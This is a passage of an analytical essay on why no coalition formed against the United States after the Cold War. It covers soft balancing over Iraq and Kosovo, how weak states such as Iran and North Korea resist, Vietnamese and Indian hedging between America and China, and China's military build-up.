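| France | Threatened to veto the second resolution | Let American military aircraft cross its airspace |
| Russia | Joined the French and German campaign | Shared intelligence and ratified a nuclear arms treaty in May 2003 |
| Turkey | Kept American ground troops out | Opened its airspace to American military aircraft on 20 March |

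Schröder could have used territorial denial, the first of Pape's tools, by closing the American bases in Germany, but he did not. The United States relied on those bases to move troops and supplies and to treat the wounded, so closing them would have hurt it far more than anything Germany did at the UN.

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, looked for rising defence spending and new alliances, the traditional signs of balancing, and found neither. They argued that American policy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, so most states had no motive to compete with the United States. What others called soft balancing seemed to them "identical to traditional diplomatic friction".

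Paul agreed that there were no new armies or alliances, so their absence does not refute him. It counts more against Pape, who thought that soft balancing might grow into military balancing. France instead rejoined NATO's military command in 2009, after 43 years outside it. But Pape's warning depended on further preventive wars, and the Bush administration did not start another.

### Russian weapons and European soldiers

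Brooks and Wohlforth examined three other supposed cases of soft balancing. The first was Russia's arms sales to China and India. The Russian government had almost stopped buying weapons, and in 2001 only a tenth of Russian defence firms received state orders, so exports kept factories open. They argue that Russia would have been just as keen to sell if the United States had cut its military budget by two-thirds.

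This argument is convincing about Russia as the seller but less so about China as the buyer. China's purchases included Russian destroyers armed with missiles that Soviet engineers had designed to sink American aircraft carriers. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that China has wanted a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949. But it would have had less use for such missiles if the United States had been too weak to send carriers there. The purchases therefore pass their test, but as ordinary internal balancing rather than soft balancing.

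Russia was also building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr. The contract was worth up to $1 billion to Russia's nuclear industry, which had few customers at home. When evidence of Iran's wider nuclear programme emerged in 2002 and 2003, Moscow pressed Tehran to accept stricter inspections and arranged for the used fuel to return to Russia. It would have been unlikely to take these steps if it had been trying to strengthen an enemy of the United States.

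The last case was the European Union's plan for its own forces, including "battle groups" of 1,500 soldiers for small crises. European officials mostly justified the plan by saying they worried that the United States would not deal with the next Balkan war for them. They were preparing for too little American involvement, which is almost the opposite of balancing.

### Kosovo as a better case

Paul's other example is stronger than Iraq. Russia and China opposed NATO's war over Kosovo, and on 26 March 1999 the Security Council voted twelve to three against their demand to end the bombing. Both governments feared the precedent, Russia because of Chechnya, where separatists had fought its army, and China because of Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. If a weak country had attacked Serbia, neither would have feared that it might intervene in Russia or China next. American power was therefore part of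 the reason they opposed the war, even by Brooks and Wohlforth's strict test.

They sacrificed little for it, though. Russia suspended its cooperation agreements with NATO, but within weeks a Russian envoy was helping persuade the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms. Russia's prime minister had called for a "strategic triangle" with China and India, but nothing came of it once all three governments saw that the United States was very unlikely to intervene on their territory.

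Paul concludes that soft balancing can influence a peace settlement even when it fails to stop a war. Kosovo legally remained part of Yugoslavia, and Russian soldiers joined the peacekeeping force. But NATO had never aimed to detach Kosovo, so Russia and China may have had little effect on the settlement. In February 2008 Kosovo declared independence, and the United States recognised it the next day.

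### A wider definition

Robert Art and the critics debated whether to widen the definition of balancing at all in Art, Brooks and colleagues (2005), *Correspondence*. Friedman and Long, in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, later applied the idea of soft balancing to a period before unipolarity, in Latin America between 1898 and 1936. American troops had repeatedly intervened in the region, and Latin American governments, which could not fight them, campaigned for an international rule against intervention. The United States accepted such a rule at conferences in 1933 and 1936.

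This case fits the concept better than Iraq does, because these states were resisting a power that sent soldiers into their countries. The result is also more impressive, although the Depression had made occupations harder to afford, and Washington was ready to give them up partly for its own reasons. The rule did not stop Washington from helping to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954.

Paul's 2018 book, *Restraining Great Powers*, goes back to the agreements among European powers after Napoleon's defeat. According to the reviews in Jervis, Chan and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable 10-29*, he now counts institutions, limited alignments, economic sanctions and the denial of legitimacy as the four instruments of soft balancing. By denying legitimacy he means showing that a great power has broken accepted rules, which reduces its support abroad and increases opposition at home. He expects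 this to work best when the great power cares about its reputation, depends on trade and does not have a strongly nationalist public.

Adding sanctions makes the concept much looser. Paul includes the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935 and American sanctions against Japan from 1938 to 1941. The League was trying to punish aggression, which scholars already call collective security, as Deborah Welch Larson points out in the roundtable. Neither case is encouraging. Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil, although soft balancing is supposed to be less provocative than military balancing.

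Steve Chan asks what would *not* count as soft balancing. If a Chinese veto at the UN counts, does an abstention mean China has decided to stop balancing? A concept broad enough to cover vetoes, tariffs and sanctions by any state against any other will always have examples, but that breadth also prevents it from explaining why states resist in one year and cooperate in the next.

### Tariffs and the missing joint response

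The concept of soft balancing has returned with President Trump's tariffs. Policy Magazine's *Restraining Trump’s America* applies it to Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and calls for a coalition of American allies that would threaten joint sanctions and trade more with one another. The article suggests this might also influence American voters who care about their country's reputation.

Countries retaliate against tariffs even from trading partners of their own size, so retaliation is not in itself balancing. But they need a joint response mainly when the other economy is too large to face alone. *An Alliance for Open Trade* (Hinz, Head and colleagues, July 2025) argued that individual retaliation was too weak to work and proposed that the EU, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea act together against politically sensitive American industries such as cars and medicines. That plan would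 have passed Brooks and Wohlforth's test, because American economic power was the reason for acting together.

The five never carried it out. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that most economies have instead tried to limit the disruption by making concessions. Soft balancing costs much less than an arms race, but it still requires governments to accept some losses together, and in 2025 most preferred to negotiate separately.

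## How did weak and hostile states resist without a coalition?

Most governments that opposed the Iraq War or Trump's tariffs did not expect the United States to attack them. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran had more to fear and fewer allies. During the Cold War, governments in their position could often turn to Moscow for weapons and protection. After 1991, these governments had to find their own ways to hurt a far stronger enemy.

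### Why losing a protector can lead to war

Most weak states give way to the United States because they would lose a fight. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro 2011) explains why a few do not. The United States has allies in every important region, and those allies have local enemies. These enemies cannot be sure that the United States will leave them alone, and no other great power can guarantee their safety. Monteiro calls this position "extreme self-help".

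A weak state with no coalition to protect it arms itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The United States demands that the programme stop, because it could hardly attack or overthrow a nuclear-armed government. The weak state may refuse, because although it would probably lose a war, giving in would certainly leave it defenceless. The United States may then attack before the weapons are ready. Each war of this kind gives other hostile governments more reason to arm.

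War can also start when a weak state misjudges what the leading state will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that Washington would let him keep it. After his defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended in 1989. The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The table gives his figures for wars between states. The last column divides the length of each period by the number of wars that involved a great power, a calculation that is not his.

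| Period | Share of great powers' years spent at war | Chance of a new war per great power per year | Average gap between new wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 4.2% | 4 years |
| 1946–1989, two | 16% | 3.4% | 15 years |
| 1990–2011, one | 59% | 18.2% | 5.5 years |

Unipolarity looks much less unusual in the last column. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so new great-power wars began more often even though each power fought less. Monteiro's figures show that the United States fought a great deal, but not that the world as a whole was more violent.

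Wohlforth (2012) made a similar objection more bluntly. He thought the years since 1990 were the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one. He called Monteiro's statistics "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also pointed out that fighting insurgents accounted for well over 90 percent of the costs and casualties of American wars since 1990, and a theory about threatened states does not explain those long campaigns.

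In an exchange that Wohlforth and colleagues published, Michael Beckley doubted that unipolarity had made nuclear weapons more attractive, since no state had started a new weapons programme after 1991. Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, is probably an exception. But Beckley is right that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran had all begun their programmes earlier, mostly with local enemies in mind. Unipolarity seems to have made these programmes more dangerous for the states running them, but not to have caused them.

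Wohlforth hoped that the Iraq war might make Washington more cautious, as the Korean and Vietnam wars had. Monteiro expected such wars to continue as long as American power was preponderant, and the attack on Iran in 2026 supports his prediction.

### Where a weak state can do damage

*Command of the Commons* (Posen 2003) explains why the United States still has trouble with weak opponents despite its large military lead. The United States commands the open sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet, meaning that it gets far more military use out of them than anyone else and would win a fight over them. Competing there requires equipment such as nuclear submarines, which cost more than $1 billion each.

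American forces enter what Posen calls the contested zone when they operate on land, below 15,000 feet, or within a few hundred kilometres of an enemy's shore. The weapons that matter there are cheap, and the defenders know the ground and usually care more about the outcome. In the 1991 Gulf War, anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles caused 71 percent of the coalition's aircraft losses and damage. In 2003 an Iraqi observer watched American attack helicopters take off and warned gunners by mobile phone. The Iraqis then cut the local electricity for a few seconds to alert the other gunners. They damaged 27 of the 35 helicopters and brought one down.

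A state that holds out in this zone can still lose things its government values. In 1999 Serbia hid its tanks and most of its mobile missiles from NATO's aircraft, but it could not hide its bridges and power stations, and their destruction helped force Serbia to accept terms.

Weak states have used four main methods, which raise the cost to the United States in different ways:

- **Nuclear programmes.** A finished weapon could turn a war to overthrow a government into the loss of an allied capital or an American city. An unfinished one gives Washington a reason to attack soon.
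- **Missiles, drones and mines.** These make nearby seas and bases dangerous. In 1988 an Iranian mine worth about $1,500 nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the repairs cost roughly $90 million.
- **Insurgency.** This makes victory expensive after the regular army has lost. About 140 American troops died in Iraq before President Bush declared major combat over in May 2003, and more than 4,000 died afterwards.
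- **Support for armed groups.** A government can hurt American forces through others and deny responsibility. The Pentagon blamed militias backed by Iran for at least 603 American deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2011.

The threat of insurgency is greatest in populous countries. Posen reports that occupying forces have needed between 2 and 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Iraq, whose population he puts at 22 million, required between 44,000 and 440,000. Iran, with about 90 million people, would require between 180,000 and 1.8 million, and the whole American active-duty military numbers about 1.3 million. The threat of insurgency is therefore a good reason not to occupy Iran, but it does little to discourage bombing.

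### Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran

| State | Nuclear programme | Other protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Stopped after 1991, though Washington did not believe it | An army weakened by war and sanctions | American invasion in 2003 |
| Libya | Surrendered from December 2003 | Very little | NATO bombing and a successful rebellion in 2011 |
| North Korea | First nuclear test in 2006 | Artillery near Seoul and a treaty with China | No American attack |
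| Iran | Uranium enriched close to weapons grade, but no bomb | Missiles, mines and allied armed groups | American attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

Saddam was in the worst position because he looked dangerous enough to attack but had nothing that would stop an attack. He no longer had a nuclear programme, but he was reluctant to make this completely clear, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him. According to Monteiro, he also expected France or Russia to prevent the war, and then American casualties to turn the American public against it. The public did turn against the war, but only after he had lost power.

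Hostile governments cite the case of Muammar Gaddafi, who agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear equipment in return for better relations with the West. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. That is unlikely, since nobody in 2003 could have planned for the rebellion. Much of Libya's equipment was also still in crates, so keeping it might not have produced a bomb by 2011. But Gaddafi had permanently given up the equipment in return for goodwill that lasted less than eight years.

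In April 2003, about two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons. Its main achievement was surviving until then. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site, but a war would have exposed Seoul, a city of some ten million people about 50 kilometres from the border, to North Korean artillery. A 1961 treaty also bound China to help defend North Korea. Monteiro's account of states without a protector therefore fits North Korea less well than the other three, and China's commitment may be part of the reason North Korea succeeded.

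Iran had neither a bomb nor a treaty of that kind. It accepted limits on its nuclear work in a 2015 agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that month, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used Maven, software that applies AI to intelligence and targeting, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

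Iran's government did not collapse, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states around the Persian Gulf. It also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, resumed its war with Israel. In March the United States began bombing Iranian boats and drones to reopen the strait.

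Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the American navy began to blockade Iranian ports. In June Trump signed a memorandum at Versailles that set a 60-day deadline for ending the war and reaching a nuclear agreement, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). By then the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and many analysts expected the agreement to collapse, as Hussain (2026) reported in *No victory, no defeat*. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States, which had lifted the blockade in June, reimposed it on 14 July. The memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

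After six months, the war with Iran was draining American weapons stocks and political support and had not settled the question of Iran's nuclear programme, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were meanwhile attacking Saudi oil facilities and airports. By late October, oil cost $112 a barrel, and the United States had quietly reduced its presence at posts in the region because of Iranian and Houthi attacks, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the November elections.

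In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The American blockade had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. In recent months the navy had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil, about 100 days of the strait's pre-war traffic. Iran could therefore make the passage dangerous and expensive, but it could not close it to ships under American escort. Trump said the blockade was working well enough that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing, though he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

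Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Posen's distinction helps explain the stalemate. American aircraft could hit almost anything they could find in Iran, but the strait is narrow and close to the Iranian coast, so small numbers of hidden missiles, drones and mines still threatened ships there.

### What Russia and China did

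Neither Russia nor China entered the war. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025 that contained no promise of mutual defence. Iran had supplied drones for Russia's war in Ukraine, but the modern Russian fighter jets it wanted had not arrived when Israel attacked in June 2025. Any secret help Russia gave in 2026 was not enough to keep American aircraft away from Tehran.

China had given Iran more valuable support in peacetime by buying around 90 percent of its oil exports, which paid for much of the state's budget. Russia and China were willing to trade with Iran and support it at the UN, but not to fight the United States for it. In September 2025 they tried to delay the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for their proposal.

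Iran's methods also made a coalition harder to form. Its missiles hit Arab neighbours that might have stayed out, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain ended up on the American side. In October the International Monetary Fund expected the region's economy to shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026. China, the world's largest oil importer, had good reason to want the strait open. A weak state that cannot reach the American economy directly has to hurt it through other countries, and those countries may blame the attacker.

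### When resistance deters and when it invites attack

An unfinished nuclear programme is dangerous to the state building it because an attack becomes more worthwhile to Washington as the programme nears success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington expects 100 units of harm from a nuclear-armed opponent, and that the opponent has a 40 percent chance of getting a bomb. An attack that halves that chance is worth 20 units to Washington, so the opponent's missiles and mines will deter it if they threaten more than 20 units of harm. If the opponent's chance of success rises to 80 percent, an attack that halves it is worth 40 units, and the missiles and mines must threaten twice as much harm. Once the opponent has a bomb, an attack can no longer prevent that and might lead to the destruction of a city.

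North Korea had its artillery in place before it began pursuing a nuclear bomb, whereas Iran came closer to a bomb while its other protection was shrinking. Israel badly damaged Hezbollah in 2024, and Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria that December. Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, but it had never done so, and American leaders could doubt that it would. Iran's resistance has done more to deny the United States a victory than it did to prevent the attack, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects beforehand.

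This reasoning explains the June 2025 attack better than the February 2026 one. The earlier bombing had already set back Iran's programme, and the attackers' killing of Khamenei suggests they wanted more than a further delay. A government that Washington wants to remove cannot make itself safe just by stopping its nuclear work, as Gaddafi's fate also suggests.

Other governments could reasonably conclude that a finished bomb protects its owner and that American promises may not outlast the president who made them. But this does not mean they should start building a bomb, because few can threaten a city as valuable as Seoul or rely on a neighbour like China to protect them during the years it would take. Without such protection, a secret programme may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

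## Why do many states avoid choosing between America and China?

Many governments trade with both the United States and China, accept some military help from one or both, and refuse to join either against the other. Scholars call this hedging, which means keeping ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. It differs from the policies of Iran and North Korea, which treated the United States as an enemy, and from those of Germany and Japan, which relied on it for protection.

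### What counts as hedging?

The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik gave one of the most influential accounts of hedging in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?* (2008). In Kuik's account, a state hedges only if it combines two kinds of policy that offset each other. It trades with a rising power, draws it into regular talks and shared institutions, and supports some of its foreign policy, so that the hedging state benefits if relations go well. It also keeps other great powers involved in the region, and builds up defence ties and forces without naming an enemy, to limit the damage if the rising power turns aggressive.

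After the Cold War, Malaysia built closer ties with China while keeping its older military ties with the United States and Britain. It agreed with China that countries with competing claims in the South China Sea should settle them one to one, and it signed a defence memorandum with China in 2005. Singapore was just as eager to trade with China but would not support its foreign policy, because a tiny state that depends on sea trade has reason to fear any dominant power in its region.

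In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), Lim and Cooper objected to counting trade and talks as hedging, since neither requires a state to give up any security. They define hedging as sending ambiguous signals about how far a state shares a great power's security interests, which gives up some protection to keep freedom of action. This definition excludes most of America's treaty allies, as well as states with serious territorial disputes with China.

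Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* found that the two definitions produce very different lists of hedgers. Lim and Cooper counted four: Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei. Kuik also counted Malaysia, Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Chen and Yang counted Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand, so only Singapore is on all three lists.

The definition of hedging matters because nearly every government wants both safety and trade. If any mixture of cooperation and caution counts, Germany was hedging when it bought Soviet gas as a member of NATO, and the United States is hedging when it buys Chinese goods and arms against China. A definition that covers Germany, the United States and Laos cannot explain why Vietnam behaves differently from the Philippines. Lim and Cooper are right to look for what a state gives up by hedging, but they go too far in leaving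 out Vietnam, which has worked unusually hard to keep both powers unsure of its position. A better test is whether a government gives up protection or profit from one power to keep its ties with the other.

### How hedging differs from soft balancing and indecision

Some scholars called France's diplomacy in 2003 soft balancing because France wanted to stop a particular American policy. A hedging state is insuring itself and may not be trying to defeat any policy. The same act can therefore be soft balancing or hedging, depending on the state's aim.

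The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main diplomatic body, seems to be hedging much more than trying to frustrate China through soft balancing. It brought the United States and Russia into its East Asia Summit in 2010, partly because China's influence was growing. That could by itself be soft balancing, but ASEAN also gave China its highest grade of partnership in 2021, at the same time as Australia, and gave the United States and India the same grade a year later.

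Kuik (2026), in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, uses the timing of Vietnam's diplomacy to argue that hedging is a deliberate choice, although critics sometimes treat it as a failure to decide. The American defence secretary visited Hanoi in the summer of 2021, and the vice president was due a few weeks later. Shortly before the second visit, Vietnam's prime minister met the Chinese ambassador and declared that Vietnam did not align itself with one country against any other. An undecided government would be unlikely to act so promptly to correct the impression that it was siding with America. Kuik somewhat weakens the argument by granting that hedging often comes from a survival instinct rather than a worked-out strategy, but an instinct can still produce consistent choices.

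### Vietnam

Vietnam learned to distrust alliances from its own alliance with the Soviet Union. The two countries signed a treaty in November 1978, and the next month Vietnam invaded Cambodia, whose government China supported. When China invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979, the Soviet Union sent weapons but did not fight. In 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a reef in the Spratly Islands, and the Soviet Union again did not intervene. It dissolved three years later. Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper rules out military alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another.

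The table shows where Vietnam and India stood with each power at the start of 2025.

| | With the United States | With China |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: military | Aircraft carrier visits, no alliance | Regular contacts, but rival claims in the South China Sea |
| Vietnam: trade | Largest export market | Largest trading partner and main supplier of parts |
| Vietnam: diplomacy | Top grade of partnership since 2023 | Top grade since 2008, and ties between the two communist parties |
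| India: military | Arms purchases, joint exercises, shared intelligence | Armed standoff on a disputed border |
| India: trade | Largest export market | Largest source of imports |
| India: diplomacy | The Quad, a group with Japan and Australia | Joint membership of BRICS and of a Eurasian security group |

In April 2025, President Trump announced a 46 percent tariff on Vietnamese goods. Within two weeks, Xi Jinping was in Hanoi signing dozens of agreements. Vietnam also reportedly agreed that month to buy at least 24 American F-16 fighters, according to 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence*. Chinese soldiers marched in Vietnam's parade marking fifty years since the end of the war with America.

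Vietnam then got the tariff down to 20 percent. In return, it promised to remove its own tariffs on almost all American goods, according to the US trade office's fact sheet *The United States and Viet Nam Reach a Framework for an Agreement*. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind this and similar deals, and Washington turned to other trade laws to replace them. In April, To Lam, the Communist Party leader, also became president and went to Beijing on his first foreign trip as president, according to TRT World's *Vietnam signs cooperation deals with China while balancing between Beijing and Washington* (2026).

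Vietnam has forgone some military help to stay neutral. Japan, an American ally, offers friendly countries free military equipment, and Indonesia accepted patrol boats. Vietnam, which has far more trouble with China at sea, said only that it would study the offer. But Vietnam has also strengthened its position in the Spratlys, where it has been enlarging every outpost it holds since 2021, on a scale that may overtake China's own building there. China has reacted much more mildly than it does to the Philippines. Kuik takes this as a sign that hedging works. That may be right, but Vietnam also has a large army and fought China hard in 1979, so Beijing has other reasons to be careful.

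Trade is the weak point in Vietnam's hedging between America and China. The United States bought 32.3 percent of Vietnam's exports in the first nine months of 2025, worth $112.8 billion, according to Le's *Vietnam, United States issue joint statement on reciprocal trade framework*. Many of those goods contain Chinese parts. Chatham House's *Vietnam’s tariff deal with Trump reflects balancing act between US and China* (2025) describes the country as an assembly line between Chinese producers and Western markets. The July 2025 deal put a higher tariff on Chinese goods that pass through Vietnam, but nobody had settled how much Chinese content would trigger it. Washington can therefore use tariffs to make hedging expensive for Vietnam without asking it to join an alliance.

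### India

India is the more important case because it is a second-tier power, but it is harder to classify. Haacke reserves "hedging" for states facing a risk that may never materialise and "balancing" for states facing an acknowledged threat. For India, China is plainly a threat. In June 2020 a fight on their Himalayan border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, and each side then moved tens of thousands of troops to the area. China is also the main arms supplier of Pakistan, which used Chinese-made fighters against India in May 2025.

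India balances against China with its own forces, but hedges over how far to rely on the United States. It trains with American forces and buys American aircraft, but Russia is still its largest arms supplier. Its government calls this strategic autonomy. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meet* (2026) describes this as dealing with several powers without letting "any one relationship" define India's choices. India has reason to be cautious, because Washington sent it weapons during its 1962 war with China, but in 1971 sided with Pakistan and sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal.

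India depends on trade with both America and China. In the year to March 2025, it sold about $86 billion of goods to the United States. It bought about $113 billion of goods from China, including electronic parts and drug ingredients that its factories need, and sold China only about $14 billion.

In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it as punishment for buying Russian oil. At the end of that month Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to China for the first time in seven years. Direct flights between India and China resumed on 26 October, and five days later India signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States. In February 2026 Washington agreed to cut the tariff to 18 percent.

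By September, relations between India and America had worsened over trade while defence ties stayed strong, according to The Star's *Will ‘transactional’ America assist India in a future border crisis with China?* (2026). The question that matters for Indian planners is whether America would help in such a crisis, and no treaty commits America to do so.

India's relations with China had improved, and Sun (2026), in *China's Strategic Reassessment of India*, notes that many observers credit the end of American "strategic altruism", the policy of helping India without asking for much in return. American pressure probably sped up the thaw but did not start it, since India and China had agreed on border patrols in October 2024, before Trump's election. Even after the thaw, Hindustan Times' *India's balancing act* (2026) still listed border tensions with China and uncertainty about the United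 States as the two problems India had to manage in October 2026.

### Which power would Southeast Asians choose?

Every year, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks people who follow or influence policy which power ASEAN should choose if forced to align with either China or the United States. For Lin, Martinus and colleagues' *The State of Southeast Asia* (2026), it surveyed 2,008 people online from all eleven ASEAN countries between 5 January and 20 February 2026, drawn from business, government, research, the media, civil society and international organisations. Of these, 52.0 percent chose China and 48.0 percent the United States. The year before, the United States had led by 52.3 to 47.7 percent.

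| Share choosing China | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| ASEAN average | 47.7% | 52.0% |

The average is fragile because it weights each country equally, so fewer than 70 people from Timor-Leste count as much as 236 Indonesians. Timor-Leste was also new to the average in 2026, and without it China's share would have been 51.4 percent. Changes within countries are better evidence, especially the 19-point swing in Singapore, but the survey does not use random samples, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered.

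Respondents were cooling on the United States more than they were warming to China. A majority chose China, even though slightly more respondents trusted the United States (44.0 percent) than China (39.8 percent). Their most common geopolitical worry, at 51.9 percent, was American leadership under Trump. *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) adds that the Iran war made matters worse. That is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it because it closed eight days before the war began.

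Which side people would pick if forced to choose is also a poor guide to policy. Malaysians chose China by two to one, yet Malaysia's defence partnership with the United States is much closer than its partnership with China, according to Kuik's *Explaining Hedging* (2024).

### When hedging stops working

States can hedge only when two powers each have something to offer them, whether markets, weapons or protection, and the danger they face is not yet pressing. Kuik thinks small states should take sides only when they face an unmistakable threat and have an ally they can count on.

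A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose joining a protector is worth 10 to a small state if the protector keeps its promise, and −10 if it does not, because the state has then made an enemy without gaining protection. In calm times hedging is worth 4, so the state should take sides only if the promise is more than 70 percent likely to hold. If a neighbour becomes dangerous and the value of hedging falls to −2, the threshold drops to 40 percent, so a serious threat can justify joining even a doubtful protector.

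This fits Finland and Sweden, which applied to NATO only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also helps explain the difference between Vietnam and the Philippines. Both have clashed with China at sea, but only the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and in 2023 it opened four more bases to American forces. But a treaty does not determine a state's policy by itself. President Rodrigo Duterte spent much of his term from 2016 to 2022 seeking closer ties with Beijing, despite the same treaty and the same dispute.

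Intense rivalry between great powers can push states into one camp. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific security network, recalls that Thailand allied with Japan in the Second World War and that Indonesia's President Sukarno sought an "axis" with China during the Cold War. Friendship between the great powers can also weaken states that hedge. Their bargaining power comes from being courted, and two powers that are making deals with each other have less need to court anyone. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, his second meeting with Trump in six months, made Indian commentators worry about India's room for manoeuvre. Hasnain, a retired Indian general, wrote in *India and the Changing Geometry of Great-Power Relations* that strategic autonomy was being tested.

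### Lost to both coalitions

Hedging cannot explain why no coalition formed in the 1990s. The Soviet Union was gone and China was still too poor to offer much as an alternative, so there was hardly a second power to hedge with. Early hedging also favored American power. The political scientist Evelyn Goh, whom Haacke quotes, argued in the 2000s that Southeast Asian states were trying to sustain American dominance in their region as a counterweight to China. They were afraid the United States would leave and did not want to balance against it.

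China has since become a real alternative to the United States, and hedging does more to explain why China has not gathered a coalition. Most hedging states are too small to change the balance of power by joining one, but India is large enough. It will not help China against the United States while Chinese and Indian troops face each other across their border. It has also declined to promise the United States help in a war over Taiwan, and American tariffs gave it new reasons to be cautious.

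Smaller states that hedge matter mainly because of their location. Vietnam has one of the best natural harbours on the South China Sea, at Cam Ranh Bay, which the American navy and later the Soviet navy used. Vietnam bans foreign bases, so the United States cannot use the harbour as a base near southern China, and China cannot have a base there either.

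## Do Russia, China and BRICS form a delayed counterweight?

There is limited evidence that a counterweight to the United States is forming some thirty years late, although China's rise, its closeness to Russia and the growth of BRICS (the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have persuaded many people that one is. Shared complaints about Washington do not make a counterweight. Better evidence would be forces built for use against the Americans, promises of mutual defence, joint planning for war, and sacrifices one partner has made for another. China has clearly built such forces. China and Russia have promised each other very little and seem to have planned only a little more, and BRICS has done none of these things.

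### Chinese forces and American weak points

In the 1990s China began to shrink its huge, antiquated army and spend more on ships, aircraft and missiles, as the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) describes in *Back to Bipolarity*. Its air force used to fly MiG-21s, a Soviet design from the 1950s, and now has a Chinese-built stealth fighter. Only the United States has more satellites. Lind considers China's conventional ballistic missiles unmatched in the world because they can hit precise targets throughout Asia. She overrates the navy, though, when she says it has four aircraft carriers and the world's largest tonnage. China didn't commission its third carrier until November 2025, and its fleet has more warships than the American fleet but much less total tonnage.

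Chinese planners chose many of these weapons to counter American forces. Lind cites Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, who found that China chose to exploit the weak points of American forces rather than copy them wholesale. Jiang Zemin, China's leader in the 1990s, wanted to "catch up in some places but not other places". In a war over Taiwan, missiles that can hit American carriers and airfields would probably be more useful to China than extra carriers of its own, and building such missiles counts as internal balancing.

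Brooks and Wohlforth are more doubtful about China's military power. In 2023 they compared China with the United States in thirteen kinds of equipment that let a country use force worldwide, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport aircraft. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. But China would need little of this equipment to fight near its own coast. A better reason to doubt its strength is that its armed forces have not fought a war since 1979. China's leaders also worry about this inexperience, which they call "peace disease".

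China has also made much less effort than it could. By Lind's estimates, it spends 1.7 to 2 percent of its output on defence, equal to 32 percent of American military spending. It would have to spend roughly 6 percent to match the Americans, which would be a heavy burden but only about half of what the Soviet Union carried.

### Was Russia reacting to NATO?

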